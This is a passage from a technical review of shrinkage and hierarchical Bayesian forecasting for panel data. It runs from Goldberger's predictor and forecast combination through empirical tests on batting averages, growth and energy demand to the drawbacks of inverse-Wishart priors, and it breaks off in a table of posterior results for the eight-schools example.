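The composite error v_i has covariance matrix Ω_i = W_iΣW_i' + σ²_iI. Its elements are correlated over time because the same deviation η_i enters every period, so a unit's past errors help to predict its next one. Arthur Goldberger showed in 1962 how to use such correlation. For this model, the best linear unbiased predictor is

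w'θ̄_GLS + w'ΣW_i'Ω_i⁻¹(y_i − W_iθ̄_GLS)

where θ̄_GLS is the precision-weighted average of the units' least-squares estimates. The first term is the forecast for an average unit. The second corrects it by the unit's past departures from the common equation, scaled by how strongly those departures should carry over to the coming period.

After a few lines of matrix algebra, this expression becomes w' times the Lindley-Smith posterior mean for known Σ and a uniform prior on θ̄. Hsiao and Pesaran describe the two models as formally equivalent. They also show that the simple average of the shrunken estimates equals θ̄_GLS, so shrinkage with known variances does not change the panel's average.

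Lung-Fei Lee and William Griffiths studied this predictor in a 1979 paper on what they called the prior likelihood, the density of the data given the coefficients multiplied by the density of the coefficients. Pesaran and colleagues list the paper beside Lindley and Smith as a source of the hierarchical approach. With Σ known, maximising the prior likelihood over θ̄ and all the θ_i gives the formula above. Maximising it over Σ as well fails because the density of the coefficients grows without limit when every θ_i equals θ̄ and Σ shrinks towards zero. This is the same collapse of the joint mode described earlier.

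The predictor is most often used in the random effects model, in which only the intercepts differ between units. The forecast Pick and Timmermann give for this case is the common regression forecast plus the unit's average past residual multiplied by Tτ²/(Tτ² + σ²), where τ² is now the variance of the intercepts. A fixed effects forecast adds the whole average residual, so it doesn't use the other units' intercepts to improve its estimate of each one.

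The non-Bayesian justification for the predictor is that it has the lowest mean squared error among forecasts that are linear in the data and unbiased. Both the error and the bias are averaged over random draws of the coefficients and the noise. For a particular unit with unusual coefficients, the predictor is biased towards the mean, like any shrinkage forecast. The result does not require normal coefficients, but if they are far from normal, a nonlinear forecast may do better. Like the posterior mean for known Σ, the predictor needs a value for Σ, and in practice forecasters use one of the estimates just described.

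### Combining the two forecasts

A third route leaves the coefficients alone and averages the individual and pooled forecasts themselves,

combined forecast = ω_i × individual forecast + (1 − ω_i) × pooled forecast

Let a = w'V_iw be the excess error of the individual forecast and b = w'Σw that of the pooled forecast in a large panel. When the regressors are unrelated to both the noise and the coefficients, the two excess errors come from unrelated sources, so the combination has excess error ω²a + (1 − ω)²b. Setting the derivative to zero gives

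ω_i = b/(a + b) = w'Σw / (w'Σw + w'V_iw)

and the excess error at this weight is ab/(a + b), below both a and b. The weight depends on w, the regressors in the forecast period. A forecaster may therefore lean towards the pooled forecast for a unit in one quarter and towards the individual forecast for the same unit in the next.

With one coefficient, w is a single number that enters every term as w² and cancels, leaving the empirical Bayes weight τ²/(τ² + V_i). With more coefficients, w does not cancel, and the two methods agree only in special cases, such as when Σ is an exact multiple of V_i.

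Suppose each unit has an intercept and one slope, the regressor has mean 0 and variance 1, T = 20 and σ² = 1, so both sampling variances are 0.05. Suppose also that the intercepts have variance 0.2 across units and the slopes only 0.01. With these true values, the shrinkage formula puts a weight of 0.80 on the unit's own intercept and 0.17 on its own slope, whatever the regressor's next value x, while the forecast combination has to use one weight for both.

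| Regressor in the forecast period (x) | Combination weight on the individual forecast | Excess error, combination | Excess error, shrunken coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.068 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.184 | 0.115 |

As x moves away from its mean, the noise in the slope estimate matters more and the combination shifts towards the pooled forecast. This also discards part of the unit's own intercept, which was worth keeping. When Σ is known, shrinking the coefficients is always at least as accurate as combining the forecasts, because the posterior mean minimises expected squared error among all forecasts, including the combination. But the combination did better than empirical Bayes in some short, very heterogeneous panels that Pesaran and colleagues simulated. The known-Σ result cannot explain this, so the cause must be the estimation of Σ or correlation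 between the coefficients and the regressors.

Pesaran and colleagues deal with that correlation by using a single weight ω for all units. It minimises the MSFE averaged over the panel and needs only three averages. Two are the panel's average excess errors from pooling, Δ, and from individual estimation, h/T. The third, ψ/T, measures how far the two kinds of error move together, which they do when past outcomes are among the regressors and coefficients differ between units. The optimal weight is

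ω = (Δ − ψ/T) / (Δ + h/T − 2ψ/T)

and it reduces to the earlier form when ψ is zero.

ψ is hard to estimate because it depends on the small-sample bias of least squares. Replacing the noise with least-squares residuals always gives zero, since those residuals are uncorrelated with the regressors by construction. Pesaran and colleagues instead split each unit's sample in half and estimate the coefficients on each half. The bias is proportional to one over the sample length, so it doubles in the half-sample estimates, and the difference between their average and the full-sample estimate measures the bias. Their estimate of Δ uses the distances between the individual and pooled estimates, which include sampling noise just as Σ̂ does, and they put the resulting error at order 1/T.

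A single weight for all units is easy to estimate because every unit contributes to it, but it treats a typical city and a very unusual one alike. According to Pick and Timmermann, Raffaella Giacomini and colleagues (2023) instead use each unit's own history to set its weight, because they want accuracy for each unit and not only on average. Their weights limit how much worse the forecast can be than the better of the individual and pooled forecasts.

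### Estimating the whole distribution of unit effects

Empirical Bayes, linear prediction and forecast combination use only the mean and covariance matrix of the coefficients. In a large panel the data contain more than that. Liu, Moon and Schorfheide (2020), in *Forecasting with Dynamic Panel Data Models*, use the whole distribution of the unit effects, for panels with many units and very few periods. Their basic model is

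y_it = α_i + ρy_i,t−1 + ε_it

in which the intercepts α_i differ between units but ρ is the same for all. More general versions allow unit-specific coefficients on trends and outside variables, but not on past outcomes. This is narrower than the Lindley-Smith model, in which every coefficient can differ.

Once ρ has been estimated, each unit's intercept can be estimated by α̂_i, the average of y_it − ρy_i,t−1 over its T periods, which has sampling variance V = σ²/T. The largest estimates tend to come from units with both a high intercept and favourable noise. Liu, Moon and Schorfheide (2017), in an earlier version of the paper, describe this as a selection bias that a prior estimated from the panel corrects.

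The correction uses a formula that goes back to Arthur Eddington and Maurice Tweedie. Let p be the density of the estimates α̂_i across units, that is, the density of the true intercepts blurred by normal noise with variance V. Differentiating p under the integral sign gives

posterior mean of α_i = α̂_i + V × (slope of log p at α̂_i)

The formula uses only the density p of the estimates, which a forecaster can draw as a smoothed histogram, and not the unobserved distribution of the true intercepts. Where p is falling, the slope of its log is negative, so the estimate moves down towards values where estimates are more common. If p is normal, this slope is −(α̂_i − θ̄)/(τ² + V), and the formula becomes the usual shrinkage towards the mean.

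Tweedie's formula improves on normal shrinkage when the distribution is not normal. In the earlier example of two hidden groups, centred on 0.2 and 0.8, normal shrinkage moves an estimate of 1.2 to 0.95 and an estimate of 0.8 to 0.69, whereas Tweedie's formula with the true density moves them to 0.82 and 0.78. Averaged over units, the excess error falls from 0.032 to 0.025, which is still about ten times that of a forecaster who knew each unit's group.

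Liu and colleagues estimate p with a kernel method, a form of smoothed histogram, and let it depend on each unit's starting value y_i0. This allows intercepts to be correlated with initial outcomes, which the Lindley-Smith second stage does not. Their main theorem shows that, as N grows with T fixed, this forecast becomes as accurate as that of an "oracle", a hypothetical forecaster who knows ρ and the true distribution of the intercepts. The theorem also covers the case in which all units are identical, where convergence is faster.

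They applied the method to the revenues of bank holding companies, in panels of 460 to 725 institutions depending on the period. The model gives each bank its own response to unemployment, an interest rate and an interest rate spread, as regulators' stress tests require. One-year-ahead forecasts were considerably more accurate than those without a prior. The estimated effect of a severe downturn on revenues was very small compared with the differences between banks. Beating forecasts without shrinkage is a modest test, because normal shrinkage would also beat them. A kernel estimate of p also needs many units, and more for each additional coefficient that varies.

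Tweedie's formula gives a posterior mean rather than a whole distribution, so it can't be used to estimate, for example, how likely a young firm is to double its staff. Laura Liu returned to a full Bayesian analysis in *Density Forecasts in Panel Data Models* (2018; final version 2023), which puts a prior on the distribution f of the unit effects. The prior is a Dirichlet process mixture, a weighted sum of normal distributions with no fixed limit on their number; how many have appreciable weight depends on the data. This lets f be skewed, have heavy tails or have several peaks. In the general version, the weights depend on the unit's initial condition, and noise variances also differ between units.

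Liu judged density forecasts by the log predictive score, the average log of the probability density that each forecast gave to the actual outcome. On this measure, the flexible prior beat several parametric priors in simulations and in data on employment at young firms from the Kauffman Firm Survey. Liu attributes the improvement mainly to the flexible prior, then to the unequal noise variances, and least to the correlation with initial conditions. In the simulations, gains could persist when T exceeded 100, so the choice of prior can matter even with a century of annual data.

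### What plug-in methods leave out

Liu objects to empirical Bayes because it treats an estimated distribution as the true one. In the simplest case, with no lagged outcome and σ² = 1, Liu (2017), an earlier version of the same paper, writes the density forecast as

∫∫ φ(y − α_i) p(α_i | f, data of unit i) p(f | whole panel) dα_i df

The three factors represent uncertainty about the coming shock, the unit's own intercept and the distribution f. Empirical Bayes replaces the last factor with a single estimate of f, so its forecast distribution is too narrow. Plugging in Σ̂, an estimate of one feature of f, causes the same problem.

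Defenders of plug-in methods reply that f is common to all units, so a panel with many units determines it closely. In the one-coefficient example, with normal coefficients and known sampling variances, the bias-corrected estimate of τ² has a standard deviation of about 0.024 for 18 units, more than the true value of 0.0208. The standard deviation falls to 0.010 for 100 units and 0.003 for 1,000. Not knowing τ² raises the excess error of the best forecast by roughly 27 percent with 18 units, 5 percent with 100 and half a percent with 1,000. The uncorrected plug-in still adds 41 percent in the limit of many units. In a large panel with short histories, then, the bias of the usual estimate does more harm than the neglected uncertainty.

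Some evidence beyond this example supports the reply. Hsiao and Pesaran report simulations in which a Bayesian estimator of the average coefficients, with a Wishart prior on the inverse of Σ, did almost as well as one given the true Σ and noise variances. But average coefficients depend on Σ much less than individual forecasts do. Pesaran and colleagues found that their forecast comparisons changed little between 100 and 1,000 units.

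The reply is weaker for panels like the growth data. A covariance matrix for eight coefficients has 36 distinct entries, and Zellner and Hong had 18 countries. The number of units also overstates the information in a panel if the units move together. Pesaran and colleagues note that pooled and Bayesian forecasts are optimal only if the units are independent or at most weakly dependent. House prices in neighbouring cities or growth rates of trading partners may be more strongly dependent than that.

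## Does partial pooling forecast better? Tests from baseball to energy demand

Shrinkage had a modest advantage in the college grades test in Lindley and Smith's paper, and some statisticians expected no more from it. In 1972 John Tukey told a meeting of the American Statistical Association that the gains from shrinkage would not exceed ten percent in practice. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, recalled this remark and answered it with three worked examples, including a forecast of baseball results.

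### Eighteen batting averages

A player's batting average is the share of official at-bats that end in a hit. Efron and Morris took 18 major league players who each had 45 at-bats early in the 1970 season and forecast their averages over the rest of the season, when each had between 70 and 586 more at-bats. The individual forecast for each player is his average over the first 45. They deliberately included Roberto Clemente, already known as an exceptional hitter, because an extreme unit is a hard case for shrinkage.

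They first transformed the averages so that each had a sampling variance close to 1. Let Q be the sum of squared deviations of the 18 transformed averages from their mean. If the players' true abilities are normal with variance τ², Q is (1 + τ²) times a chi-squared variable with 17 degrees of freedom. The reciprocal of that chi-squared variable has mean 1/15, so 15/Q is an unbiased estimate of 1/(1 + τ²), the weight on the common mean. Q was about 19, which gave a weight of 0.79 to the common mean and 0.21 to each player's own average.

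The total squared error was 17.56 for the individual forecasts and 5.01 for the shrunken ones, a ratio of 0.29. The shrunken forecast was closer for 15 of the 18 players. The gain looks so large partly because the target, an average over hundreds of at-bats, contains little noise. In forecasts of a single at-bat, the same improvement in the estimates would have lowered the MSFE by less than 2 percent, so Tukey's figure may be about right for many economic series.

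Clemente was one of the three players whose forecasts shrinkage made worse. He had hit .400, the shrunken forecast was .290, and he went on to hit .346. Efron and Morris also tried limiting how far any estimate could move. With a loose limit, the forecast for Clemente was .334 and the total error fell further, to about a quarter of the individual forecasts' total error. With a tighter limit, the total error was higher than with no limit.

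Efron and Morris used no hyperprior. They estimated τ² once, at 0.26, and tried no other value. Their table of averages is enough to work out what other values would have done. With a weight λ on the player's own average, the total error is

5.66 − 7.06λ + 18.96λ²

Complete pooling (λ = 0) gives a total of 5.66, hardly worse than the 5.01 they obtained. The total stays below 6 for any λ up to 0.4, or any τ² from zero to two and a half times their estimate. The uncorrected plug-in from the previous section would have set λ at 0.53, for a total of 7.2. The test is therefore strong evidence against individual forecasts but gives very little guidance on how to choose τ². This is because the players' averages differed barely more than luck alone would produce, since Q would have been about 17 if all the players had been equally good.

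### Growth rates pooled across countries

In 1987 Antonio Garcia-Ferrer, Richard Highfield, Franz Palm and Arnold Zellner ran an early test in economics. They used the growth equation described at the start to forecast output growth one year ahead for eight European countries and the United States from 1974 to 1981. Zellner and Hong, who extended the study, report that its median root mean squared error (RMSE) over the nine countries was 2.23 percentage points for individual forecasts and 2.22 for pooled ones. A third method, which averaged each country's own forecast equally with the mean forecast of all nine countries, did much better, with a median of 1.78. This method has no prior for Σ. Zellner and Hong derive it from a loss function that penalises a forecast for being far from the average outcome as well as from the country's own.

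Much of that gain disappeared when Zellner and Hong added three more years. For 1974 to 1984, the median RMSEs were 2.41 for individual forecasts, 2.26 for pooled ones and 2.31 for the averaged ones. When they added nine countries, pooling again looked much better, with a median of 2.01 against 3.33 for individual forecasts. But the individual forecasts for these countries were a poor benchmark, because repeating last year's growth rate gave a median of 2.82.

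More surprisingly, the median RMSE fell from 2.62 to 2.28 when Zellner and Hong replaced the 18 countries' individual forecasts each year with the mean of those forecasts. This suggests the individual forecasts were noisy.

Zellner and Hong's partial pooling estimates, which use the shrinkage parameter γ described at the start, come from the g-prior, a special form of Σ that Zellner had proposed a few years earlier. The g-prior sets the prior covariance matrix of country i's coefficients to V_i/γ, a multiple of the sampling covariance matrix of that country's own estimates. The matrices in the Lindley-Smith formula then cancel, so every coefficient gets the same weight. Zellner and Hong tried seven values of γ, and theirs is the only test in this section that systematically varied the tightness of a prior.

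| γ | Weight on the country's own estimate | Median RMSE, 18 countries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.22 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2.21 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 2.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00 | 2.14 |

Most of the gain comes from the first step away from individual forecasts toward pooling. The median changes by less than 0.1 percentage points between γ = 1 and complete pooling. As in baseball, a forecaster who shrank the estimates substantially would have done well with almost any prior.

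However, the grid covers only one dimension of the prior. The g-prior cannot pool slopes more strongly than intercepts, and the weight stays the same as a country's history gets longer, whereas under a fixed Σ it would change. Zellner and Hong left prior distributions for the variances behind γ to future work.

The choice of regressors mattered more than the choice of γ. When Zellner and Hong added a forecast of median growth across the 18 countries to the pooled equation, the median RMSE fell from 2.14 to 1.90. With a worse forecast of the same variable, it rose to 2.46. *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Pooled International Data* (Mittnik, 1990) re-examined the nine-country study and found that a smaller model with no lags of growth generally forecast better than the original equation. Shrinkage may therefore have helped in these data partly because the original equation had too many coefficients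 for twenty years of data.

### Energy demand

Energy economists used shrinkage to estimate how strongly demand in each place responds to price and income, because estimating each place separately often gave implausible results. Maddala, Trost and colleagues (1997), in *Estimation of Short-Run and Long-Run Elasticities of Energy Demand from Panel Data*, studied 49 US states over 21 years. Separate regressions for each state gave several coefficients the wrong sign, a statistical test rejected equal coefficients across states, and shrinkage gave more reasonable values. According to Pick and Timmermann, the paper used Lee and Griffiths's shrinkage estimators, which include an empirical Bayes version and a Bayesian one that avoids simulation.

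Plausible coefficients do not guarantee good forecasts. In 2002 Badi Baltagi, Georges Bresson and Alain Pirotte used the same data to compare the forecasts of ten estimators that give all states the same slopes with those of nine that do not, including the shrinkage estimators. As Huang, Lee and Ullah (2019) describe it, the estimators with common slopes gave the best out-of-sample forecasts. Baltagi, Bresson and colleagues (2003), in *Homogeneous, heterogeneous or shrinkage estimators*, made a similar comparison for gasoline demand in 21 French regions from 1973 to 1998, and earlier studies by Baltagi and others did so for gasoline and cigarettes. Trapani and Urga (2009), in *Optimal Forecasting with Heterogeneous Panels*, review these comparisons and report that estimators with common slopes forecast best at every horizon. They call this puzzling, because the data generally reject equal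 slopes.

Part of the answer is that rejecting equal slopes does not mean that pooling forecasts worse, an objection Kutta, Schumann and Dette raise to such tests. But this explains only why common slopes beat individual estimates. Partial pooling with the right Σ should beat both.

One candidate explanation is the estimate of Σ, since the uncorrected plug-in shrinks too little. For one coefficient in a large panel, the excess error of the plug-in forecast is larger than that of the pooled forecast whenever

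τ² < (√2 − 1)V, or about 0.41V

where V is the sampling variance of a unit's estimate. So there is a range of moderate heterogeneity in which the units really do differ, the correct partial pooling forecast is best, and the usual empirical Bayes forecast still loses to pooling. Whether the energy panels fell into this range is a guess. Trapani and Urga's review gives the rankings but does not describe the priors or estimates of Σ behind the shrinkage forecasts, and it does not mention anyone trying a second one.

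The "pooling" estimators that did best in these comparisons were random effects regressions and fixed effects regressions with instrumental variables. Both let the intercepts vary and keep the slopes equal, so they are special cases of the Lindley-Smith model. The comparisons were therefore between different forms of partial pooling, and the estimators that did best used a very tight prior on the slopes and a looser one on the intercepts.

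Shrinkage did better in a panel of firms. *Tobin q*, by Baltagi, Bresson and Pirotte, forecasts the investment of 337 US firms between 1982 and 1998 from a model in which investment depends on a firm's market value relative to its assets. Trapani and Urga report that Bayesian estimators forecast best in that study. The hierarchical Bayes forecasts used computer code from Hsiao and Tahmiscioglu, who had studied the same investment model with Pesaran, so the prior was presumably theirs, a Wishart distribution for the inverse of Σ. Shrinkage may have done better here because firms differ more than states do. But Σ can also be estimated much more precisely from 337 firms than from 21 regions, and comparing the studies cannot separate the two explanations.

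More recently, Huang and colleagues returned to state energy data from 1997 to 2012 and found that combined forecasts did best. Nilsen, an economist at the University of Stavanger, points out that although shrinkage became popular in demand studies, few researchers paid attention to confidence intervals.

### Migration to Germany

Brücker and Siliverstovs (2006), in *On the estimation and forecasting of international migration*, compared more than 20 estimators on migration flows to Germany from 18 source countries between 1967 and 2001. Fixed effects forecasts, which assume common slopes, and hierarchical Bayes forecasts, which use shrinkage, were both among the best, and neither was clearly better than the other. Separate regressions for each country gave mediocre forecasts, and a pooled regression with a single intercept forecast clearly worse than fixed effects.

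Source countries have lasting differences that a migration equation does not capture, such as language, distance and the number of earlier emigrants. A single intercept ignores these, which probably explains why the pooled regression did badly. Fixed effects pools the slopes but not the intercepts by assumption. The hierarchical forecast did as well, even though the amount of pooling for each coefficient had to be estimated from the data through Σ. This is an advantage because a forecaster does not usually know in advance which coefficients differ. The abstract reports a single hierarchical Bayes estimator and does not name its prior.

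### Simulated panels with more or less heterogeneity

Trapani and Urga suspected that the rankings differed from study to study because the panels differed in heterogeneity, so they simulated panels in which they could control it. Each unit follows

y_it = α_i + β_i y_i,t−1 + γ_i x_it + u_it

where γ_i is now the coefficient on the outside variable x_it. All three coefficients vary around common means, and a single number H scales the variation. For α_i and γ_i, H is the standard deviation across units. They compared 28 estimators, 18 with common slopes, five that start from separate regressions and five shrinkage estimators, in 5,000 simulated panels for each design. The forecasts run ten periods ahead and take the future values of x as known.

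Their main measure is Theil's U, the square root of the ratio of summed squared forecast errors to summed squared outcomes, so forecasting zero in every period gives a U of 1. The table gives the lowest U in each group for the case where the units depend on each other only weakly and the noise has no serial correlation.

| T | N | H | Common slopes | Separate regressions | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
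| 5 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.441 | 0.443 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.424 | 0.425 | 0.426 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.424 | 0.426 | 0.425 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.9 | 1.206 | 1.430 | 0.499 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.913 | 0.425 | 0.357 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.924 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

When H is 0.1, common slopes win by margins too small to matter, and a formal test found no significant difference between them and shrinkage. The comparison also slightly favours common slopes, since the best of 18 attempts will tend to look better than the best of five. The separate regressions look good at low H because the best method in those rows averages the unit-level estimates, which gives every unit the same coefficients. When H is 0.9, common slopes forecast badly, and shrinkage is far ahead at T = 5 but only slightly better than individual forecasts by T = 20. The advantage of shrinkage is that it stays close to the best group in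 nearly every row, while each of the other groups is very poor in some.

The exception is a very short panel whose units depend strongly on each other. With T = 5 and three coefficients to estimate, individual forecasts had U values above 10,000, and shrinkage forecasts, which start from the same kind of estimates, carried over some of the error. In the panels of ten units with strong dependence, the best shrinkage forecast had a U of 135 at low heterogeneity, compared with 0.76 for common slopes. Trapani and Urga attribute this mainly to the prior, which ignores correlation between units. With T = 10 or more, shrinkage was generally best in strongly dependent panels, unless the noise was also close to a random walk.

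The point at which the ranking changes is less clear. Trapani and Urga also simulated H = 0.5 and found essentially the same results as for 0.1, though they do not print the figures. This is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic for one coefficient. A standard deviation of 0.5 is a variance of 0.25, so with a noise variance of 1 and a regressor with mean square 1, individual estimates should become more accurate than pooled ones after about four periods. Unit-specific intercepts in many of the 18 common-slope estimators may explain part of the difference.

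They then used H to explain the earlier forecast comparisons. They calculated H from the gap between the largest and smallest coefficients in each study, which gave 0.18 for cigarettes, 0.18 for French gasoline and 0.43 for migration. All three are below 0.5, where common slopes did best in the simulations. This explanation is weaker than it looks because it leaves out the sampling variance of the units' estimates, which also affects the ranking, so an H of 0.18 may be negligible in a noisy panel but large in one with little noise.

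The same difficulty affects their practical advice, which is to estimate each unit separately, then use common slopes if the spread of the coefficients is small and shrinkage if it is large. That spread includes sampling error. With noise and regressor variances of 1, the estimated slopes of identical units would have a spread of about 0.22 at T = 20 and 0.45 at T = 5, so a forecaster with a short panel would see heterogeneity where there was none.

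### One prior at a time

Trapani and Urga compared 28 estimators, but they report hierarchical Bayes forecasts under only one hyperprior, using the prior structure of Hsiao, Pesaran and Tahmiscioglu. A poor result for hierarchical Bayes could therefore come from partial pooling itself or from that prior, and their design cannot separate the two. Comparisons on real data have the same problem, because moving from a fixed effects regression to a hierarchical Bayes forecast simultaneously changes which coefficients can vary, how the forecaster estimates Σ and how strongly the estimates shrink.

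In the two cases where researchers varied the amount of shrinkage, or published enough data for others to do so, accuracy hardly depended on it. But the baseball players and most of the countries were unusually alike relative to the noise, so nearly complete pooling was close to the best choice, and any prior that allowed strong shrinkage would have led to it. Both cases also reduce Σ to a single number. Neither result carries over to a panel in which the intercepts differ widely and the slopes only slightly, because one number cannot describe the right amount of shrinkage for both. Measuring the effect of a prior there requires keeping the panel, regressors and model fixed while changing the prior, as Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann later did.

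## Why a prior for the covariance matrix is hard to choose

A forecaster who wants to change only the prior for Σ, with the panel and the model fixed, needs a family of priors to choose from. The usual family is still the inverse-Wishart, which Lindley and Smith adopted with some reluctance in 1972. It makes computation easy but commits the forecaster to beliefs about Σ that are easy to overlook.

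### The inverse-Wishart prior

The Wishart distribution extends the chi-squared distribution to matrices. Draw ν vectors from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix C, multiply each by its own transpose and add up the products. The sum has the Wishart(ν, C) distribution. Σ has an inverse-Wishart distribution if its inverse has a Wishart distribution, here in the form

Σ⁻¹ ~ Wishart(ν, (νS)⁻¹)

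which gives Σ the density

p(Σ) ∝ |Σ|^(−(ν+K+1)/2) exp[−½ tr(νSΣ⁻¹)]

where |Σ| is the determinant and tr adds up the diagonal entries. Authors differ on whether the scale matrix includes the factor ν. The S in Lindley and Smith's joint-mode formula corresponds to νS here.

The inverse-Wishart prior is convenient because it is conditionally conjugate. Given the unit-level coefficients and their mean, the posterior of Σ is also inverse-Wishart, with ν + N degrees of freedom and with νS increased by the sum over units of (θ_i − θ̄)(θ_i − θ̄)'. A Gibbs sampler can draw Σ from it in one step. The prior acts like ν extra units whose coefficients scatter around the mean with covariance matrix S.

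The density integrates to one only if ν is greater than K − 1, and Σ has a prior mean only if ν is greater than K + 1. The mean is then νS/(ν − K − 1), which can be far from S. With eight coefficients and ν = 10, it is ten times S. Bouriga and Féron (2011), in *Estimation of covariance matrices based on hierarchical inverse-Wishart priors*, write the posterior mean as a weighted average of the prior mean and the sample covariance matrix, with weights that depend on ν and the sample size. A common default is ν = K + 1 with a diagonal S, because every correlation then has a uniform prior between −1 and 1. For this default the posterior mean, given the coefficients, is

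posterior mean of Σ = G + (K + 1)S/N

where G is the average of (θ_i − θ̄)(θ_i − θ̄)' over the units. The second term is what the prior adds.

### One ν for every variance

Under an inverse-Wishart prior with ν degrees of freedom and scale matrix νS, the variance of the jth of K coefficients, Σ_jj, is distributed as νS_jj divided by a chi-squared variable with ν − K + 1 degrees of freedom. S_jj can differ between coefficients, but ν is the same for all of them.

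Suppose a model has an intercept and one slope. The forecaster knows fairly well from an earlier panel how much the slopes vary, but has little idea how much the intercepts vary. With ν = 3, each variance lies between 0.5 and 29 times its entry in S with 90 percent probability. With ν = 30, the range is 0.7 to 1.7 times. The forecaster wants the wide range for the intercepts and the narrow one for the slopes, but has to choose one ν for both.

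A high ν also restricts the correlations. If S is diagonal and ν = 30, the prior for the correlation between intercept and slope is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.18. Knowing the size of a variance is no reason to believe the two coefficients are nearly unrelated. In *Visualizing Distributions of Covariance Matrices*, Tokuda, Goodrich and colleagues drew 1,000 matrices at a time from inverse-Wishart distributions with four variables. They also found that raising ν from 5 to 54 tightly concentrated both the standard deviations and the correlations.

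### No room for complete pooling

Complete pooling of a coefficient is correct when its variance across units is zero. The inverse-Wishart density vanishes there, and it does so very fast. With ν = K + 1, the prior probability that Σ_jj is below a value x is

exp[−(K + 1)S_jj / (2x)]

With two coefficients, the probability that a variance is less than a tenth of its entry in S, S_jj, is three in ten million, while the probability that it is more than ten times S_jj is 14 percent. With eight coefficients, the variance is below S_jj with a probability of only about 1 percent, so a forecaster who enters a best guess as S is in effect setting a lower bound on the variances.

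Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, points out that data can never rule out a variance of zero, because the likelihood of the variance, after averaging over the coefficients, remains positive there. In Efron and Morris's batting averages for 18 players, for example, the likelihood of no differences in ability is 95 percent of its maximum. Polson and Scott (2011), in *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter*, conclude that a prior density should not vanish at zero. A density that does vanish there pushes the posterior away from zero, most strongly where shrinkage would help most.

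A prior that avoids zero is useful when a forecaster takes the mode of the posterior instead of averaging over it. The mode can otherwise collapse to complete pooling, as happened with Lindley and Smith's method, and a density that falls to zero at the boundary prevents this. Gelman's blog post *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018) favours a gamma density with shape 2, which keeps the mode off zero but lets it come as close as the data require. The inverse-Wishart density falls to zero much too fast to allow this.

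### Variances and correlations move together

With ν = K + 1 each correlation has a uniform prior, which looks neutral. But the uniform distribution is an average over all possible variances. Once the variances are known, the prior for the correlation is far from uniform. In a model with two coefficients, ν = 3 and S equal to s times the identity matrix, the density of the correlation ρ, when both variances equal σ², is proportional to

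(1 − ρ²)⁻³ exp[−3s / (σ²(1 − ρ²))]

Integrating this gives the probability of a correlation stronger than 0.5 in either direction, which would be 50 percent under a uniform prior.

| Both variances | Prior probability that the correlation exceeds 0.5 in size |
|---|---|
| A quarter of s | 0.7% |
| Equal to s | 25% |
| Four times s | 75% |

A forecaster using this prior therefore assumes that coefficients are almost uncorrelated when they differ little across units and strongly correlated when they differ a lot. No economic theory suggests this. Tokuda and colleagues also found that, under this prior, a large variance for one coefficient makes a large variance for another more likely.

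If the variances are small compared with S, the prior removes most of the information that a unit's estimate of one coefficient could give about another.

### The same S in different units

If an interest rate is entered in percentage points and its coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.1 across units, the variance of the coefficient is 0.01. If the forecaster enters the rate as a fraction, 0.05 instead of 5, each unit's coefficient becomes 100 times larger and the variance becomes 100. This rescaling changes the hierarchical forecast under an inverse-Wishart prior with S equal to the identity matrix, but it leaves the individual and pooled forecasts unchanged.

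With two coefficients, 100 units and ν = 3, the prior adds 0.03 to the variance. This raises the variance from 0.01 to 0.04, four times its true value, if the predictor is measured in percentage points, but only from 100 to 100.03 if it is measured in fractions. A forecaster who switches from percentage points to fractions would have to multiply the corresponding entry of S by 10,000 to keep the same prior.

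Alvarez, Niemi and Simpson (2014), in *Bayesian Inference for a Covariance Matrix*, found this problem in real data. They estimated correlations between the yearly counts of ten bird species in the Superior National Forest from 1995 to 2013. Surveyors made about 500 surveys a year, so the counts can be yearly totals or averages per survey, and the choice should not affect the correlations. The inverse-Wishart prior reproduced the sample correlations very well with totals but shrank them strongly towards zero with averages. For example, the average counts of the least flycatcher and the hermit thrush have standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.13. By the conjugate formula, the default prior reduces the correlation between them to about an eighth of its sample value, even with 19 years of data.

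Alvarez and colleagues recommend rescaling each variable to a variance of 1 before using this prior. That works for bird counts, which are observed, but not for unit-level coefficients, whose variance is unknown. Standardising the regressors and the outcome makes S independent of the units of measurement, but the forecaster still has to decide how much the standardised coefficients differ across the panel.

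### What "vague" does to a variance

When people know little about a mean, they often give it a normal prior with a very large variance. This prior has little effect because its density is nearly flat wherever the data could plausibly place the mean. A large S does not weaken the prior for Σ in the same way, because S determines where the inverse-Wishart puts its probability as well as how spread out it is. A forecaster who sets S to 100 times the identity matrix is assuming that the units differ enormously. With two coefficients, 100 units and ν = 3, the prior adds 3 to the estimate of each variance. If the true variance is 0.02, the estimate is about 150 times too large, and the forecasts are practically the same as those made from each unit's data alone.

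The opposite approach is to give the prior very little weight. For a single coefficient with variance τ² across units, the inverse-Wishart becomes the inverse-gamma(ν/2, νS/2) distribution. The usual "noninformative" choice in the BUGS software was the inverse-gamma(ε, ε) prior, with a small ε such as 0.001. That value corresponds to S = 1 and ν = 0.002, so the prior counts as 1/500 of a unit.

Gelman tested it on eight randomised experiments, one per school, on coaching for the verbal part of the Scholastic Aptitude Test. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) explains that each school's estimate is the slope on coaching in a separate regression that also controls for pupils' earlier test scores. The data therefore have the same form as a panel of eight units with one varying coefficient. The estimated gains were 28, 8, −3, 7, −1, 1, 18 and 12 points,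 with standard errors from 9 to 18. Scores on the test range from 200 to 800, and Gelman put a realistic upper limit for τ, the standard deviation of the true effects across schools, at about 100 points.

These data provide little information about τ. The likelihood is highest at zero and falls to 40 percent of its maximum at 10 points and 5 percent at 20. Gelman plotted the posterior under the first three priors below. The medians are calculated from the eight estimates and their standard errors. The last row uses an even smaller ε.

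| Prior | Posterior median of τ, in points |
|---|---|
| Uniform on τ | 5 |
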